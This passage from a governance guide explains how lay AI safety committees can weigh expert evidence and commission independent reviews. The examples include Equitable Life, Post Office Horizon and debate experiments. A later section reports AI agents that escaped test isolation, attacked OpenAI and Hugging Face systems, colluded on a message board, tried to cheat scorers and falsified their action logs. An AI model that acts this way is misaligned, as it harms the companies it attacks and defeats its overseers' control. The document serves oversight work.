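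Her criteria are harder to apply to AI than to climate science. Climate scientists publish their work in peer-reviewed journals and largely agree about the cause of warming. AI developers write many of their risk reports internally, and specialists disagree widely about how dangerous the models are. A director who looks for a consensus will often find none, but knowing that is useful if a manager claims that "the field" supports a release.

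A more general objection to both philosophers is that laypeople mistake fluency for competence. Goldman thinks a quick, smooth reply may suggest that an expert has considered the point before, but he accepts that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are. In experiments described by the US National Institute of Justice, a forensic scientist's experience seemed to influence mock jurors more than whether the scientist's methods had scientific support, although experience did not seem to change their verdicts.

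The philosophy article *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that trying to settle disputes between experts will not reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement. This is a serious objection for jurors, who must choose between whichever witnesses the lawyers call. Directors are better placed because they can get more evidence. They can also be less swayed by fluent speakers if they get written answers before hearing the speaker, and question the person who ran the test instead of the company's best presenter.

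### Why a second opinion must be independent

An invented example shows how much an independent opinion can add. Suppose 10 per cent of models like the one before the committee are unsafe. Management declares 99 per cent of the safe models safe, but also 60 per cent of the unsafe ones, because its tests miss the danger or it reads the results too generously. An outside reviewer, working independently, declares 90 per cent of the safe models safe, along with 20 per cent of the unsafe ones.

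The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 models:

| Models | Unsafe | Safe | Chance that a model in this group is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Management says "safe" | 60 | 891 | 6.3% |
| Management says "safe" and the reviewer agrees | 12 | 802 | 1.5% |
| Management says "safe" and the reviewer disagrees | 48 | 89 | 35% |

Management's assurance that a model is safe lowers the chance of danger only from 10 to 6.3 per cent (60 ÷ 951), because management would have said the same about most unsafe models. If the reviewer agrees, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent, and if the reviewer disagrees, it rises to about 35 per cent. Most disputed models are still safe, so disagreement is a strong reason to investigate but does not prove danger.

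Now suppose the reviewer only repeats management's tests and always gets the same results. All 951 models that management called safe pass again, including the 60 that are unsafe. The chance that a model called safe is unsafe stays at 6.3 per cent, so the committee learns nothing from the second report.

Goldman proves a more general version of this point. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The agreement can therefore be worthless even if the second expert sometimes disagrees. If a reviewer endorses 80 per cent of management's "safe" verdicts whether or not they are correct, the endorsement also leaves the chance at 6.3 per cent.

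Many reviewers are only partly independent. One might rely on management's results in half of the reviews and do original work in the other half, without the committee knowing which. This reviewer's agreement lowers the chance of danger to about 4 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a fully independent reviewer. Disagreement still raises it to 35 per cent, because the reviewer disagrees only after doing original work. A committee should therefore be less reassured by this reviewer's approval than by an independent reviewer's, but take an objection from either equally seriously.

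Management's statement that a model is unsafe is also strong evidence that it is. Management says this about 40 of the 100 unsafe models and only 9 of the 900 safe ones, so a model it calls unsafe has about an 82 per cent chance of being unsafe. This is why statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight.

The example makes independence look easier to achieve than it is. The dangers in the 60 unsafe models that management passed are probably the hardest to find, so a reviewer may miss more than a fifth of those models. If the reviewer missed half, the chance that a model passed by both management and the reviewer is unsafe would fall only to about 3.6 per cent. Reviewers' independence also depends on how the committee chooses and pays them.

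No committee knows the real percentages. The most important one for judging management's assurance is how often management calls an unsafe model safe. If that figure were 90 per cent instead of 60, the assurance would lower the estimated chance of danger only from 10 to about 9 per cent. Directors can't calculate the figure from a risk report, but the register of predictions and the safety team's history of unwelcome conclusions would give them some idea of it.

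### Experiments with lay judges

Psychologists have tested how well laypeople judge expert evidence, mostly in mock trials, and the results suggest that good questioning may not be enough. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises two experiments that Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera published in 2019. They varied the quality of a psychologist's intelligence testing. In some versions the test was unreliable, and in others the psychologist knew what result to expect, which can bias the scoring. A cross-examination that exposed these faults did not help 192 mock jurors evaluate the test.

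Professional standing gave little protection either. In the other experiment, 111 judges were as likely to admit evidence that had been poorly tested as evidence that had been well tested. A retired judge on a safety committee may still fail to recognise a weak test, despite long experience of expert witnesses.

In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one of whom relied on much stronger research. Jurors were more likely to side with that expert if they also heard a cross-examination about the flaws in the weaker research than if they heard only about the experts' credentials and similar matters.

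The kind of flaw may explain part of the difference. According to the Palo Alto summary, cross-examination in two earlier studies helped jurors notice that an experiment lacked a control group (people who did not receive the treatment), but did not help them notice subtler faults, such as a tester who knows what result to expect. This is another reason to test directors' understanding during induction.

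Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, found that an opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at detecting flaws. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, suggests that jurors come to see experts as "hired guns" and conclude that scientists do not agree. A committee that hears a critic may react the same way and rely instead on its trust in the chief executive.

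AI researchers have studied a similar question because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

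In one study, human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after hearing a single adviser and 60 per cent without help. Letting the judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. When the researchers used AI judges and made the AI debaters and advisers more persuasive, the judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. A director who hears from only one presenter may therefore judge less accurately as that presenter becomes more persuasive.

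These judges had advantages that a committee lacks. The researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who performed best. A program also marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

Later experiments with people found smaller benefits from debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent after debates but fell from 61 to 60 per cent after a single adviser. The adviser did the most damage when it argued for a false answer to people who had started with the right one. Only 49 per cent of them still gave the right answer at the end.

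In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested participants on little-known scientific and technological developments, selecting them so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After debates between two copies of the same AI model, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent, which is still not much better than a coin toss. A single adviser again brought no improvement.

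The same study compared ways of combining several people's judgements. After the debates, majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65 per cent of the time. Discussion in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before and 62 per cent after. These results favour asking directors to write down their view, and how sure they are of it, before they discuss a disputed claim.

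Debate does not always help. Carro and colleagues note that short debates failed to help judges in early experiments, and that AI judges with the same information as the debaters often did as well answering on their own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate did best of four kinds of oversight, though all four succeeded less as the overseen system grew stronger.

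The mock trials and AI debates differ in too many ways to compare directly. The debates may have produced better results partly because the debaters answered each other over several rounds and, in Khan's experiment, the judges could rely on checked quotations. A committee could copy both features. The manager and the critic would see the same evidence and exchange short written replies, and someone outside both teams would check every figure and quotation against the original records. An ordinary board presentation consists of one adviser taking questions, and all three experiments with human judges found that hearing a single adviser was worse than hearing a debate.

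### Equitable Life

The directors of Equitable Life, a British insurer owned by its policyholders, relied on one adviser for years. The company had sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into a yearly income. According to Professional Adviser's *Key findings from the Penrose Report*, managers decided in 1983 to cover the cost of the guarantees by paying smaller final bonuses. The board did not hear of this until 1993, and policyholders did not hear until 1995.

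In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the way the society had set these bonuses. According to the Equitable Life Inquiry, the ruling created a liability that the society had not acknowledged and forced the board to look for a buyer. The society closed to new customers that December. About 800,000 people lost money, according to Accountancy Age's *Penrose blames former Equitable management*.

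The government asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate, and he reported in 2004. The non-executive directors had no training as actuaries, the specialists who calculate whether an insurer can pay what it has promised. They depended on the advice of Roy Ranson, who for several years was both the chief executive and the society's appointed actuary. The Independent reports that the other board members revered him and never questioned his decisions. Penrose concluded that their dependence on Ranson left them "largely incapable of exercising any influence" on how he and his colleagues ran the society.

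Penrose also found, in a passage that a minister read to Parliament (Hansard, 2004), that the directors' information was too fragmented and their collective skills inadequate. They had no effective way to ensure that someone examined the actuarial reports in detail and told the board what they contained. Penrose left it to the courts and Ranson's professional institute to decide whether Ranson had breached his duty.

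The Independent also reports that the non-executives said in their defence that they had relied on the society's auditors, its regulators and the Government Actuary's Department. Penrose accepted that some of them had not known about the bonus policy. Their defence has some force, because lay directors must rely on somebody and these were respectable institutions. But an outside body's failure to object is reassuring only if it has examined the right question. To the extent that these bodies worked from figures supplied by the society's own actuaries, their agreement was also weak evidence, as it is when a reviewer repeats management's tests.

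The directors would have found reasons for concern through indirect assessment, which required no actuarial mathematics. The man who advised them on whether the society could afford its promises was also responsible for its commercial success. When they learned of the policy in 1993, they could have asked why nobody had told them for ten years, and what the society would owe if a court rejected it. An actuary from another firm could have estimated the amount.

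Expert advice helps only if directors can use it. The British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, relying on evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. The Post Office Project quotes a review which found that the company had commissioned considerable expert advice but had difficulty "knowing what to do with the advice or findings when presented with them". A director needs to bring questions to the meeting that can show whether a conclusion is well supported.

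### Questions to ask about a capability threshold

Suppose managers tell a safety committee that a new model "does not reach the threshold" for biological weapons. In this invented example, the safety framework sets the threshold at the point where people with basic scientific training complete twice as many steps of a dangerous task with the model as they would with an ordinary search engine. The testers used a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. A director asks five questions:

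| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you test? | Our standard biology tests, which are among the most thorough in the industry. | Thirty volunteers planned the task with the model and thirty with a search engine. We used the version we plan to release, but turned off its refusals. The group with the model completed 1.4 times as many steps, and the true figure is probably between 1.1 and 1.8. We did not test laboratory work. |
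| What result would have changed your conclusion? | Clear evidence of danger. | A range that included 2. We sent that rule to the company secretary on 3 March and started the trial on 10 March. |
| How hard did the testers try to bring out the ability? | Very hard. An outstanding team worked on it for weeks. | Two virologists and an engineer spent 15 days improving the instructions and tools. Practice scores were still rising when they stopped, so a patient attacker might do better. |
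| Who disagrees? | Nobody. The whole team supports the conclusion. | One of our six biologists. She thinks that paid volunteers make less effort than a real attacker. I have attached her note, and she can speak to you on Thursday. |
| What are you assuming? | Nothing unusual. | That a good written plan shows what people could do in a laboratory. We have little evidence for that. We also assume that nobody will soon release a tool that makes the model more useful. |

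The strong answers sound less reassuring than the weak ones, so a director who judges by confidence will prefer the weak ones. The strong answers are better because they include details a lay director can check. The director can ask the company secretary when the rule arrived, compare the version numbers and telephone the biologist. In Goldman's terms, the managers have added exoteric statements, which a layperson can check, to an esoteric claim.

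The director should next compare the test with the threshold's wording. The framework refers to completing steps of a task, but the volunteers only planned them. If planning is easier than laboratory work, the model may help less in practice than it did in the trial. But if the model is especially good at correcting mistakes in the laboratory, the trial may have missed its most dangerous use. A lay director can notice the mismatch and ask a biologist which of these errors is more likely.

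Directors can find out whether a safety test could have gone against management by asking what result would have changed the conclusion. If managers would have called the model safe whatever the result, the test provides no evidence of safety. If they can't name a result that would have changed their conclusion, the test may still be good, but they probably decided what the scores meant only after seeing them. The committee should then have a specialist who doesn't know the company's conclusion interpret the results again.

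The answer about effort matters most here because the upper end of the range, 1.8, is close to the threshold of 2, and the testers stopped while practice scores were still rising. The director can ask what the testers would try with another ten days and how much the score rose in the last five. If it was still rising quickly, the claim that the model does not reach the threshold is too strong. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the model did not reach it in this trial with this amount of effort.

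When managers say nobody disagrees, the director can ask whom they consulted and whether those people could answer privately. When someone disagrees, the most useful question is what evidence would change their mind. If the biologist says a repeat with better-motivated volunteers would satisfy her, the committee has a specific test to consider. An objection that no evidence could answer gives the committee less to act on, though it may still be correct.

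Managers can usually list many assumptions, so the director should ask which one would reverse the conclusion if it were wrong, and how the company could test it. In this case it is probably the assumption that good written plans lead to good results. A small supervised laboratory study with a harmless organism might show whether they do, and the managers can estimate its cost and duration.

The managers weakened their case by being candid, and the committee should be careful not to punish them for it. Directors can trust the managers more for their candour while treating the conclusion as less certain.

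Managers will also learn to prepare for the five questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses the similar problem of a person deciding whether to accept an AI model's answer, and separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both can happen with the rule that the testers sent on 3 March. The check would pass a false claim if the testers had already run a private trial and chosen a rule that suited the result, so the committee can ask for a log of every run, including practice runs. A director would carry out the check incorrectly by looking at the date typed on the document instead of the date the secretary received it, so the committee can have a second member repeat the check.

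## Independent advisers, auditors and evaluators

Part-time directors can make simple checks themselves, such as comparing two dates or phoning a dissenting biologist, but few can spend a week reading test logs, so a committee can have someone else do it. Independent assurance is a check of management's claims by people who do not report to the managers they are checking. How much directors learn from it depends largely on the terms of the work, which they can judge without technical training.

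### Five kinds of assurance

| Kind | What the reviewer usually sees | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser retained by the committee | The committee's papers, and whatever the committee can obtain | The company, from a budget the committee controls | The committee |
| Internal audit, a team of employees who check whether the company follows its own rules | Systems, records and staff, all year | The company, through salaries | The board, usually through a committee |
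| Outside evaluator | The models and documents that a contract allows, often for a few weeks | The company, or the evaluator's own donors | Usually management, and the public in part |
| Embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months | In principle, much of what an employee sees | The company or donors | Whoever the contract names |
| Statutory auditor, whom the law requires the company to have | Whatever the law entitles the auditor to see | The company | The board and, in part, the public |

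An adviser helps directors understand a risk report and prepare questions but seldom tests anything, whereas evaluators do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. Internal auditors check whether the company skipped a step in its own safety framework, which neither an adviser nor an evaluator would normally notice.

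Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in his 2023 article *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that an internal audit team could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. The team has to be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that part-time directors need "an independent ally in the company", and that internal audit can be one.

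An ethics board, which a company sets up to promote ethical conduct, could add another layer of oversight. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could commission outside audits and report to the directors' risk committee. But they also warn that most members would lack the expertise to review risk practices, and that a part-time group might not have the time. Other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to do it. The ethics board may also have no power. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

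### Nuclear safety review boards

American nuclear plants have long used standing review groups. When a company used a committee, a 1976 industry standard, ANSI N18.7, called for at least five members, with only a minority from the plant's operating staff. Together, the reviewers had to cover subjects such as nuclear engineering, chemistry, metallurgy, instruments and radiation safety. Plant licences typically required the group to meet at least every six months and to examine safety-related changes, breaches of the rules and unexplained faults.

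An AI developer could copy much of this. Its review board might have two people who design tests of AI models, a biologist, a security specialist and someone who has run a hazardous plant, with no more than two of the five employed by the company. Because the same people return every few months, they learn how the company works and can check whether managers fixed the problems identified last time, which a reviewer on a two-week contract can't do.

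The nuclear boards typically reported to the executive in charge of nuclear operations, but an AI developer's equivalent board should report to the safety committee.

A standing group can also miss things for years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had a review board the whole time the damage was developing. Reviewers who meet regularly with the same managers can come to accept the same explanations, so the committee should replace some of the reviewers every few years.

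### An engagement from start to finish

Suppose that a safety committee wants to know whether the company would notice an AI agent leaving its test environment. The committee could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the question.** Managers propose, "Does our monitoring meet the internal standard?" The answer could be yes even if the standard is weak. The committee asks instead, "If an agent got out, how soon would a person know, and could that person stop it?" It also writes down what the review will leave out, and why.
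2. **Choose the reviewer.** The committee considers at least three candidates, including one whom managers did not suggest. Each declares any shares in the company, other contracts with it and recent talks about a job there.
3. **Fix the payment.** The committee sets the fee before work starts and pays all of it whatever the findings, even if the company ends the review early. The reviewer agrees to take no other work from the company for a year.
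4. **Agree the access.** The reviewer lists the systems, records and people needed, and keeps a log of every request that managers refuse or delay. The committee's chair settles refusals within two working days. Staff can talk to the reviewer without a manager present.
5. **Control the drafts.** The committee receives the first draft when managers do. Managers can correct facts and mark trade secrets for removal from any public version. They comment in writing, and the reviewer decides what to change.
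6. **Deliver the report.** Every director gets the whole report, including the confidential parts and the log of refusals. The reviewer then meets the committee without managers.
7. **Check the repairs.** Managers answer each recommendation with a date, and the reviewer returns after 90 days. Only the committee can end the work early.

The fifth step is a compromise, because reviewers make mistakes about systems they have known for only a few weeks, and managers are often the only people who can correct them. If the committee sees both the first draft and the managers' comments, it can tell corrections from attempts to soften the conclusion.

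### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office got almost all of these steps wrong. The government-owned company runs most of its branches through self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 it gave them Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system, which sometimes showed money missing when it was not. The Post Office made subpostmasters pay the supposed shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those prosecuted by other authorities.

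The directors who had to deal with the complaints were not computer specialists. Alice Perkins, who became chair in 2011, had been a senior civil servant. That September she met a partner from Ernst & Young, the Post Office's statutory auditor. Her note of the meeting, which the public inquiry later examined, described Horizon as a real risk, included the question of whether it recorded data accurately, and mentioned that people suspected of fraud were blaming the system. The auditor's job was to check the company's accounts, which could be broadly right even if one branch's figures were wrong.

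In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no system-wide problem, but it also described two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding, although even a fault that affected only some branches could lead to an innocent person being imprisoned. The directors needed to know whether Horizon could have created the shortfall in a particular prosecution. They didn't need to understand software to see that this was a different question from whether the problem was system-wide.

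A week after that report, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, wrote that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had failed to tell courts about defects he knew of. This put past convictions in doubt. The board met the next day. Susan Crichton, the general counsel, had expected to speak about the Second Sight review, but she waited outside while Paula Vennells, the chief executive, presented the paper. Perkins told the inquiry that she had not seen Clarke's advice.

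The directors wanted more reassurance, and in 2014 the Post Office commissioned Deloitte, which studied documents about Horizon's design but did not test the system. Deloitte still noted a way to add transactions to a branch's accounts centrally without the subpostmaster's agreement. The Post Office was publicly denying that this was possible. Deloitte prepared a separate, shorter briefing for the board.

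Second Sight asked for complete prosecution files but did not get them. In March 2015, the Post Office gave notice to the firm, which was about to finish a second, more critical report.

Tim Parker took over as chair later that year and, at a minister's request, had the barrister Jonathan Swift review the whole affair. Swift reported in February 2016 and recommended further work, including on whether outsiders could change branch accounts. Parker did not give the report to the full board. He told the inquiry he had followed legal advice about keeping it confidential. When subpostmasters sued that spring, lawyers advised him to end the review, and what remained of the technical work continued under the lawyers' control.

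The High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon had contained defects that could cause false shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". That volume covers the victims and their compensation, and leaves the board's conduct to a later one. The evidence about who received which report comes mainly from documents and witnesses, and several of the witnesses were defending their own reputations.

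Between 2012 and 2016, accountants, consultants and senior barristers reviewed Horizon for the Post Office, and each found part of the problem. A director could have insisted on reading every report in full and asked to meet Second Sight before the company dismissed it. Legal confidentiality would be a weaker excuse for withholding reports from directors at a Delaware company. Delaware courts generally treat directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers, so a chair can't ordinarily keep legal advice from the rest of the board.

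### The review of the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed outside review of an AI incident so far concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, while the company was testing its models' hacking ability, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

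OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Some also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions, and the reviewers found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts.

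These findings would have been much weaker if the review had ended on schedule. OpenAI first planned for the reviewers to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, received some 200 more, and wrote in their drafts that they couldn't tell how much was missing. They later estimated that they had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, found that the share was roughly 30 per cent, and invited them back for a third visit with about 1,200 transcripts. By then they had spent six days on site and could account for over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board.

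The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has described the access a thorough investigation needs. The table compares that access with the access the reviewers got.

| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | No access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI had shut away after the incident |
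| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The scope of the review matters even more to directors. It covered how the agents behaved, why, and whether they worked together or hid what they did. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The parties left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A safety committee would want to know why staff made that decision, but the outside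 reviewers had no mandate to investigate it.

They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, traces the problem back about two months, to models that learned during training how to reach the internet without permission. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, but a committee could have included the question of a pattern in the terms of the review.

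OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the review. The reviewers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company. They stand by their conclusions and wrote that, except where they had said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to them. They also acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for reviewers to have the same access and editorial freedom as American air-crash investigators.

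It is unclear whether the directors received the findings directly. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review. But according to the reviewers' timeline, they sent each draft to OpenAI and received feedback and redactions. The timeline lists no meeting with directors. The version they gave the company contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the published version contained 30. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold the other extracts from competitors, but not from the committee. Its members should have read the private drafts and asked the reviewers which questions they would have added to the review.

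### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

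Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Faculty may do excellent work, but a lay director can see that an unwelcome report could harm Accenture's large commercial partnership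 with Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Organisation | Question | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | OpenAI chooses which staff its team can speak to |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards? | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
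| Transluce | Are OpenAI's tests of model behaviour good enough, and what do they miss? | No publication of results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What can the inner workings of models reveal during training? | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a longer visit intended for early 2027. Apollo's terms contain some good protections. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

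Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has an interest too, but readers can check its main points against the published terms. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise of employee-like access. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An internal audit team could do that without showing trade secrets to outsiders.

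Outside scrutiny works only if staff feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Directors can't tell from press reports who is right, but OpenAI's committee could ask to see the evidence for the dismissals. It could also have someone outside management ask the remaining staff whether they now avoid evaluators.

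### Reviews that a policy or law requires

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, outside experts without major conflicts of interest review the company's risk reports in some circumstances, and they see the reports with little or nothing removed. METR's review of the 2025 pilot report on sabotage was an early trial of the idea. A company can rewrite its own policy, so the safety committee should have to approve any change to these provisions.

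The White House accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) but doesn't specify how the reviews should work. The wording is loose enough that OpenAI counts its four November agreements towards this promise. Since each company's board committee is to receive the reports, a lay committee can reasonably insist on deciding what question the reviewers should answer.

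Illinois goes further with Senate Bill 315, which requires audits from 2028. A legal requirement stops managers from cancelling an audit because they dislike what it is likely to find, as the Post Office did with Second Sight, but it doesn't guarantee that the auditor will examine the right thing. Ernst & Young audited the Post Office every year, as the law required, while the prosecutions continued. Committees that commission voluntary reviews before 2028 will at least know which questions a routine audit leaves out.

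### Objections

Few people are qualified to do this work. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, and the same ones recur. METR, for example, has examined OpenAI's incident, is examining Anthropic's, and reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage. It also grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, one of the ties he would have to declare on OpenAI's committee. Committees can save these specialists for questions that need them. An accounting firm can check whether the company ran every test its framework requires, and a security firm can try to get past the monitoring.

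Auditors being paid by the companies they audit is a familiar problem in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services to it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later moved the power to appoint auditors and set their fees from managers to audit committees, though companies still pay those fees. It also barred auditors from selling their clients most kinds of consultancy and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

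An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face review, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and still depends on developers for access. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A committee can reduce this dependence by promising access for several years and allowing only the directors to withdraw it.

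Short reviews miss flaws that longer ones find. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center's testers found two flaws that they first thought nobody could exploit. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. If the testers had stopped earlier, they would have reported both flaws as harmless. Directors can ask any reviewer what another month of work would have added.

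Outside reviews have limits besides time. The Hugging Face reviewers had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors the reviewers did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings beyond those tested. A favourable review may therefore give little assurance, even if it is honest and careful.

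The hardest objection is that lay directors can't tell a good audit from a poor one, and if they could judge the reviewer's methods, they might not need the reviewer. Public inspectors check the quality of accounting firms' audits, but AI evaluators have no equivalent inspectors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Standards written by the companies under review will not fully answer the objection.

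A committee can test the reviewer directly by having a trusted engineer hide five known weaknesses in a copy of the monitoring system and tell only the committee's chair. A good reviewer with an 80 per cent chance of finding each weakness will find at least four about 74 per cent of the time. A poor reviewer with a 30 per cent chance for each will do so only about 3 per cent of the time. Directors don't need technical expertise to count how many weaknesses the reviewer found. However, engineers can hide only the kinds of weakness they already know about, so a reviewer who finds all five might still miss a new kind.

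The committee can also pay a second specialist to spend two days reading the first one's working papers and listing what is missing. This costs far less than a second review. But the field is small, so the two specialists probably know each other, and the second opinion may not be independent.

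## How a lay committee approves, delays or stops a release

Once the reviewers have reported and the managers have made their case, a safety committee can approve a release, approve it with conditions, delay it or stop it. Companies differ in how much of this the committee can do alone. OpenAI's committee can halt a release by itself, while the members of Anthropic's committee would probably have to persuade the rest of the board.

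### Who decides at each company

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject the safeguards that its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. That oversight could consist only of reading about decisions afterwards. The committee also has stronger powers, including the authority to delay a release, which it has had since 2024. OpenAI confirmed these powers in agreements with two state attorneys general when it restructured its business in October 2025.

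The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- A contract between the non-profit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
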